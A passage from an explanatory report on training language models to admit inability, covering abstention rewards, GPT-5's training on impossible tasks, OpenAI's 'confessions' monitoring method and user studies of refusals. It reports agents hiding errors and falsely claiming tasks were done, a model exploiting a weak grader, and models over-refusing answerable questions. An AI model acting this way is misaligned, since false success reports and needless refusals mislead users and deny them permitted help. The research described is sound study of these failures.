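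Without that study, the existing evidence separates some explanations better than others. The decline of the apology showed that copying explains policy refusals poorly. Experiments directly support ignorance as an explanation, because models failed less often when the prompt stated their limits or a tool returned an explicit error. But ignorance can't explain why agents receive an error message and leave it out of the report. Some kind of reward for finished-looking answers explains that better.

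The evidence does little to show which of the two kinds of reward is responsible. Commercial models usually go through both preference tuning and outcome-based reinforcement learning, and outsiders can't remove one of them. The difference between OpenAI's o-series and GPT models suggests outcome-based training, while the changes in hedging and follow-up questions suggest preference tuning. But these are different behaviours, and each could easily come from a different kind of training.

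Researchers could test this properly with an open model that has a saved copy from each stage of training. The main difficulty is choosing the document that the base model continues. A phone call between friends encourages Bea's kind of refusal, while a chat with an AI assistant may lead the model to imitate ChatGPT, whose replies are now common on the web. Researchers would therefore need to test every version of the model in the same range of settings, including a conversation with a booking clerk.

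Each request should also come in a possible and an impossible version, and the text should state clearly what the speaker can and can't do. If the base model wrote softened refusals to the impossible requests and the preference-tuned copy wrote promises, then the model had copied the way people refuse and tuning had overwritten it. If the base model already wrote promises, raters could at most have encouraged them. If false reports of finished work appeared only after outcome-based training, the first thing to change would be how that training is scored.

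## Training models to say plainly that they cannot do something

When a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a model loses nothing by guessing. The most direct remedy is to penalize wrong answers. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained models with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. The developer sets λ according to how much harm a mistake would do.

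### When an answer is worth the risk

If an answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it earns on average

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × λ

and "I don't know" earns 0. Answering therefore pays only when

*p* > λ / (1 + λ).

The threshold is 50% when λ = 1 and 10/11, or about 91%, when λ = 10. A model with an 80% chance of being right should answer when λ = 1, since its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points. It should decline when λ = 10, since that score falls to 0.8 − 2 = −1.2.

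Mohamadi and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with different penalties and tested each version on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. Some of the shares below are calculated from the others.

| Penalty (λ) | Threshold for answering | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.6% | 11.4% | About 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% |
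| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

On average, both versions declined problems that weren't worth the risk under their own penalty. Per 100 problems, the λ = 1 version gave about one fewer right answer and about five fewer wrong ones than the version that always answered. If the two were otherwise equally good at maths, only about one in six of the declined problems would have been answered correctly, far below the 50% threshold. The same estimate for the λ = 10 version is about three in four, still below its 91% threshold.

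However, the version with the higher penalty (λ = 10) gave up about three right answers for each wrong one it avoided. That may be sensible for medical advice, but it is wasteful for homework help.

The researchers also trained a smaller model on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. With λ = 1, it declined about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones, and its errors fell from about 15% to below 2%. With λ = 10, it declined 97% of the easy puzzles at one stage of training but only 10% later. With λ = 20, it eventually declined every puzzle.

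Telling a model about the penalty after it was trained had much less effect. Mohamadi and colleagues put questions in maths, medicine and science to 11 of the leading models of the time, and warned them of penalties as high as 100 points. The models typically declined less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. Kalai and colleagues tested newer models, which declined more often as the credit for declining rose, but still not often enough.

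### False claims that a problem has no solution

"I don't know" can mean that a problem has no solution, or that it has one the model can't find. The difference matters because a user who believes there is no solution will stop looking for one. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a method called UnsolvableRL to train models to state which situation they were in.

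They built a training set of 637 puzzles and maths problems, 289 of them unsolvable. To make an unsolvable maze, for example, they blocked a square that every route passed through. For the maths problems, they had a language model plant a contradiction in a problem that it could already solve. The main rewards were:

- +1 for a correct answer, or for correctly calling a problem unsolvable
- 0 for a wrong answer
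- −0.5 for calling a solvable problem unsolvable.

The last of these, the penalty, keeps the model from scoring well by calling every problem unsolvable. Before training, Qwen3-4B solved 43.4% of the solvable test problems. If it did equally well on the training problems and always tried to answer, it would average about 0.24 points per problem. Without the penalty, it could average 0.45 by calling every problem unsolvable, since 45% of them were. The penalty lowers that average to 0.18, so trying to answer scores higher.

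The penalty is too small to prevent every careless claim that a problem is unsolvable. If a problem has probability *q* of being unsolvable, the claim's average reward is *q* − 0.5 × (1 − *q*), which is positive whenever *q* is above one-third. A model that can't solve a problem could therefore still increase its average reward by calling the problem unsolvable, even when it is probably solvable.

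Peng and colleagues gave the model a more honest option by also rewarding it for saying a problem was "beyond my capabilities". During training, the model attempted each problem several times. The reward for saying this was proportional to τ − β, where β is the share of attempts that were right and τ is a target that rises during training. If the target is 0.8 and two of eight attempts are right, the model gains points for saying it. If seven of eight are right, it loses points, because it could probably have solved the problem.

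After training, Qwen3-4B identified 87.5% of the unsolvable problems, up from 38.8%, and solved 69.4% of the solvable ones. On contest maths, where contradictions are harder to spot, it identified only 40.4% of the unsolvable problems. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B identified 95% of the unsolvable easy mazes but solved none of the solvable ones, so it may have been calling mazes unsolvable without checking.

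Penalizing false claims of unsolvability also requires training on some problems that really are unsolvable. When the researchers kept the penalty but left those problems out of training, the share of unsolvable problems that Qwen3-1.7B identified fell from 68.8% to 4.2%. Every claim of unsolvability during that training was false and therefore penalized, so the model learned to avoid such claims.

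### Learning when to stop

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats "I don't know" as one kind of fallback. Others include undoing changes to a database and passing the task to another model. Success earns 1, a fallback earns *c* (a number between 0 and 1) and an error earns 0, so a model should attempt a task only when its chance of success is above *c*. This is the same rule as before on a different scale, with *c* = 0.8 corresponding to λ = 4.

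Standard reinforcement learning often fails with these rewards. The model attempts each task several times, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. A weak model rarely succeeds early on, but it can easily fall back and get *c*, so it soon falls back nearly every time. Almost all its attempts then get the same reward, so training has little to compare. Arora and colleagues prove that the push towards any other outcome shrinks to zero as the model approaches always falling back.

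In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) ran into a related difficulty when they trained models to answer "Unknown" if a premise was missing. When every attempt at a problem was wrong, all the attempts got the same score and the model learned nothing. They added a correct worked solution to each group of attempts, but this works only if the developer has such a solution.

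Arora and colleagues changed the quantity that training maximizes. Their method, GracefulRL, uses

(1 − *c*) × log(probability of success) + *c* × log(1 − probability of error).

The logarithm makes rare successes count for more. Suppose *c* is 0.4 and a model succeeds 1% of the time, makes errors 1% of the time and falls back the rest of the time. If it doubles its success rate to 2% by falling back less, its average reward rises by only 0.006, but the new quantity rises by about 0.42. In practice, however, training can reinforce success only after the model succeeds in at least one sampled attempt.

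The researchers first tested GracefulRL on a small network that navigates mazes. The network could try to reach a goal or take an easy path to a safe square as a fallback. With *c* = 0.4, two standard methods soon trained it to go to the safe square every time. With *c* = 0.1, one of them trained it to ignore the safe square almost entirely. GracefulRL produced more successes and fewer errors than the alternatives tested, with less careful tuning of *c*.

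They then trained two small Qwen3 models on about 17,000 maths problems. Each model learned five levels of caution at once, and a sentence after each problem, such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing," set the level. In a similar experiment, Mohamadi and colleagues' model had responded only weakly to the stated penalty. Arora and colleagues' larger model responded strongly on AIME, a difficult school maths competition. The table also includes a third test, the game Minesweeper.

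| Test | Credit for falling back (*c*) | Success | Error | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0 | About 21% | 79.1% | About 0% |
| AIME | 0.8 | About 18% | 8.9% | About 73% |
| Minesweeper | 0 | 67.4% | 17.0% | 15.6% |
| Minesweeper | 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% | 16.6% |
| Minesweeper | 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% | 20.8% |

The approximate AIME figures assume that the model always answered when *c* was 0. On that assumption, setting *c* to 0.8 lowered its success rate by 3.1 percentage points, or about one in seven of its right answers, and removed nearly nine in ten of its errors. The model was still overconfident, because it should have answered only when it was at least 80% sure, but only about two-thirds of the answers it gave were right. It would have scored slightly higher by declining every question.

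Some of the caution carried over to other subjects. Arora and colleagues tested their model on AbstentionBench, a collection of questions, many without a proper answer, from fields such as history and medicine. They used a score that falls if a model declines too few questions or declines the wrong ones. Their model's score rose from 0.472 at *c* = 0.2 to 0.677 at *c* = 0.8, compared with 0.590 for an ordinary chat model of the same size.

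In Minesweeper, the player uncovers squares one at a time and loses by hitting a mine. Avoiding every mine without finishing the board counted as a fallback. Here, rewarding the fallback made the model succeed more often and make fewer errors. The researchers suggest that safer play leaves the model with boards it can still finish. The version trained only to win made more mistakes near the end, when it had nothing to gain from playing safe.

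The maths model's reasoning before "I don't know" includes some familiar explanations that assign no fault. One example expresses doubt that the model can solve the problem in "the time allowed", and another mentions needing techniques it isn't "currently recalling". These reasons may be true, but the training didn't check them because the reward depended only on the outcome. Arora and colleagues didn't test coding agents or long tasks, where false reports of success can do the most damage.

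### How OpenAI trained GPT-5 to admit failure

In these experiments, "can't" usually means that a model is unlikely to find the right answer. Other tasks are impossible for the model, such as making a call when it has no phone line. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes giving GPT-5 tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. These included coding projects far too large for it and questions that required a browsing tool when the tool was returning error codes.

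This training probably helps explain why GPT-5 gave far fewer deceptive replies than o3 on tests of the same kinds. In the coding tests, it did better on 10 of the 11 types of obstacle. It improved much less on AbstentionBench, declining 53% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 44% for o3. This may be because the training taught GPT-5 to report the obstacles OpenAI had built into its tasks, more than to recognize limits in general. Noticing a false premise may also be harder than reading an error code.

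In December 2025, OpenAI described a method called confessions, which leaves a model's answer as it is and asks for any admission of failure afterwards. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a report stating what the answer was supposed to achieve, whether it did, and any uncertainties. During training, a separate grader scores the report only for honesty, and nothing in the report affects the reward for the answer, so a model that hid a failure in its answer doesn't increase its reward by hiding it again in the report.

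In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but some of the counts are wrong. In the confession, it reports that it didn't meet the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those where it behaved well, so the share of failures it didn't confess is higher. It would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of the cases and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth. OpenAI found that most of the missed confessions came from confusion about the instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed, so confessions can't reveal failures that a model doesn't detect.

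In another experiment, OpenAI trained the model with a weak grader that it could fool. The model increasingly exploited the grader in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI suggests that telling the truth was easier than inventing a story that would convince the grader.

A confession, though, won't help a user who is waiting for a phone call unless someone passes it on. The model writes one only in response to a system message, and its original answer can still say "Done". OpenAI describes the method mainly as a tool for monitoring and diagnosis.

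### How users react to a no

A developer who wants a model to say in its answer that it cannot do something has to decide how to word the admission. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of denial in two studies, one about technical limits and the other about policy restrictions. Participants found brief denials without a reason more frustrating, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked denials that steered them towards something else.

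Most other studies concern policy refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people rate replies to requests that could be innocent or harmful, and told each person which motive to imagine. Participants reacted worst to a flat refusal and somewhat better to one with a reason, particularly when judging how open the model was. Of the replies that withheld something, they preferred vague, general information on the topic with no explicit refusal.

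That preference is a poor guide to how a model should say it can't do something. Zheng and colleagues write that such a reply creates an "illusion of compliance". When the obstacle is a safety rule, the user at least gets some harmless information. But if a chatbot that can't phone the restaurant answers with general remarks about changing bookings, the user may not realize that nobody has called.

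People seem to resent refusals less when the model can't help than when a policy forbids it. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two models' replies and vote for the better one. Ordinary replies won 36% of the time, refusals for technical reasons or lack of information 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds 8%. The two kinds of refusal followed different requests, so wording doesn't explain the whole gap. Longer refusals that addressed the user's topic did better.

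Training on votes like these causes trouble because an honest "I can't" usually loses. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that users can prefer a wrong answer even when they doubt it. Each of the 599 participants read 18 replies to general questions. Some replies were true, some false, and in most groups two or four said only that the system was unable to answer. Participants rated the false replies as less accurate than the true ones, but were still more satisfied with the false replies than with the refusals. They had nothing to lose by believing a false answer, which may have made refusals look worse than they would in real use.

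The system told some participants why it refused, citing either a lack of relevant information or conflicting information. When it refused two questions, giving a reason raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When it refused four, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. Refusing some questions didn't make the system's other answers seem more accurate.

The reasons in this experiment were invented. The researchers already had verified correct answers from the same models to every question, and they assigned the refusals and reasons as part of the design. Participants were still happier when a refusal came with a reason. Training a model on user ratings can therefore teach it to give reasons, but not to make sure they are true.

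### What an honest inability statement can keep

Bea's refusal of Rose's coffee contained thanks, a hedge and a reason. A model can keep some of these without misleading anyone.

| Human practice | Example from a chatbot that can't make calls | Can it stay? |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | "I don't have a phone line." | Yes, if true |
| Alternative | "I can draft an email to the restaurant." | Yes, alongside the limit |
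| Apology or thanks | "Sorry, I can't make calls." | Yes, if short |
| Hedge | "I'm not sure I can make calls." | Only if the system really is unsure |
| Question first | "What name is the booking under?" | No, unless the limit comes first |
| Refusal left unsaid | "Restaurants get busy in the evening." | No |

A reason is especially useful because it can replace the refusal. In Rossi and colleagues' recordings, people most often refused by giving a reason without saying "no". This can be plain when the reason is the missing ability itself. A chatbot that says "I don't have a phone line" tells the user directly that it won't call, whereas Rose has to work out that Bea isn't coming when Bea mentions her newspaper advertisement.

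Offering an alternative is honest as long as the model doesn't hide that the original request remains undone. A good reply to the restaurant request might be, "I can't make phone calls, so your booking hasn't changed. I can draft an email if the restaurant accepts changes that way." The first sentence gives the limit and its consequence. Stating the consequence also matters in longer tasks, where an agent should say which files it didn't read or which payment it didn't make.

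When a model asks a needless question or never states its refusal, the user has to work out that the answer is no. People can often tell from a pause or a tone of voice, and Vicky could ask Karen directly if she wasn't sure. A chatbot user may have no such clue and may already have closed the conversation. A late "no" is less harmful, but a user who reads only the first line can miss it, especially if that line is a compliment about the evening's plans.

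Developers should be wary of training models to open every inability statement with the same words. In Kim and Kim's experiments on harmful requests, starting refusals with a fixed sentence made models decline more harmless questions, while giving only reasons made them decline fewer. Nobody appears to have tested whether a fixed opening has the same effect in inability statements. If it does, a specific reason such as "I don't have a phone line" would be safer than a stock "I'm unable to help with that".

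### Saying "I can't" too often

Training a model to say that it cannot do something may also lead it to say this about things it can do. Nahar and colleagues cite an evaluation in which one Llama 3.1 model had the lowest rate of invented answers when it answered, but wrongly declined 57% of answerable questions. In *The Art of Saying No*, Brahman et al. (2024) found that directly retraining chat models to decline more requests could make them refuse too often and reduce their general abilities. Training only a small number of added parameters gave a better balance.

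The reward scheme also affects how often a model declines and how often it answers correctly. Peng and colleagues compared UnsolvableRL with TruthRL, an earlier method that also rewards a model for refusing when it is uncertain. Qwen3-1.7B declined 18.6% of problems and got 39.0% right with TruthRL, compared with 10.6% and 45.5% with UnsolvableRL.

A model may accurately admit that it didn't solve a problem, then solve it on another try. Mohamadi and colleagues gave their λ = 1 puzzle model the same puzzle again when it said "I don't know", and its overall accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. Many of its admissions therefore described a single attempt and not a lasting inability. In those cases, "I didn't solve this" would have been more accurate than "I can't solve this", and the user would have known that trying again might help.

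It is easier to establish whether a model can do something when the task depends on tools, because the developer knows which tools the system has. Wrongly saying "I can't make calls" is as false as wrongly saying "Done", and it can turn users away from a service that would have worked. The instructions that Tang and colleagues added to prompts more than doubled over-refusal when models had a working scheduler. OpenAI's tests for deception on impossible tasks wouldn't reveal this problem, because every task in them is impossible.

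Training could address both errors by presenting the same request with and without a phone tool. Suppose a model earns 1 point for making the call when it has the tool or for saying it can't when it doesn't, and loses 1 point for falsely saying that it can't call or that it has called. If half the cases include the tool, a model that always says "I can't make calls" averages zero. So does a model that makes the call whenever it has the tool but reports "Done" every time. To score higher, a model has to check whether it has the tool and tell the user the truth.
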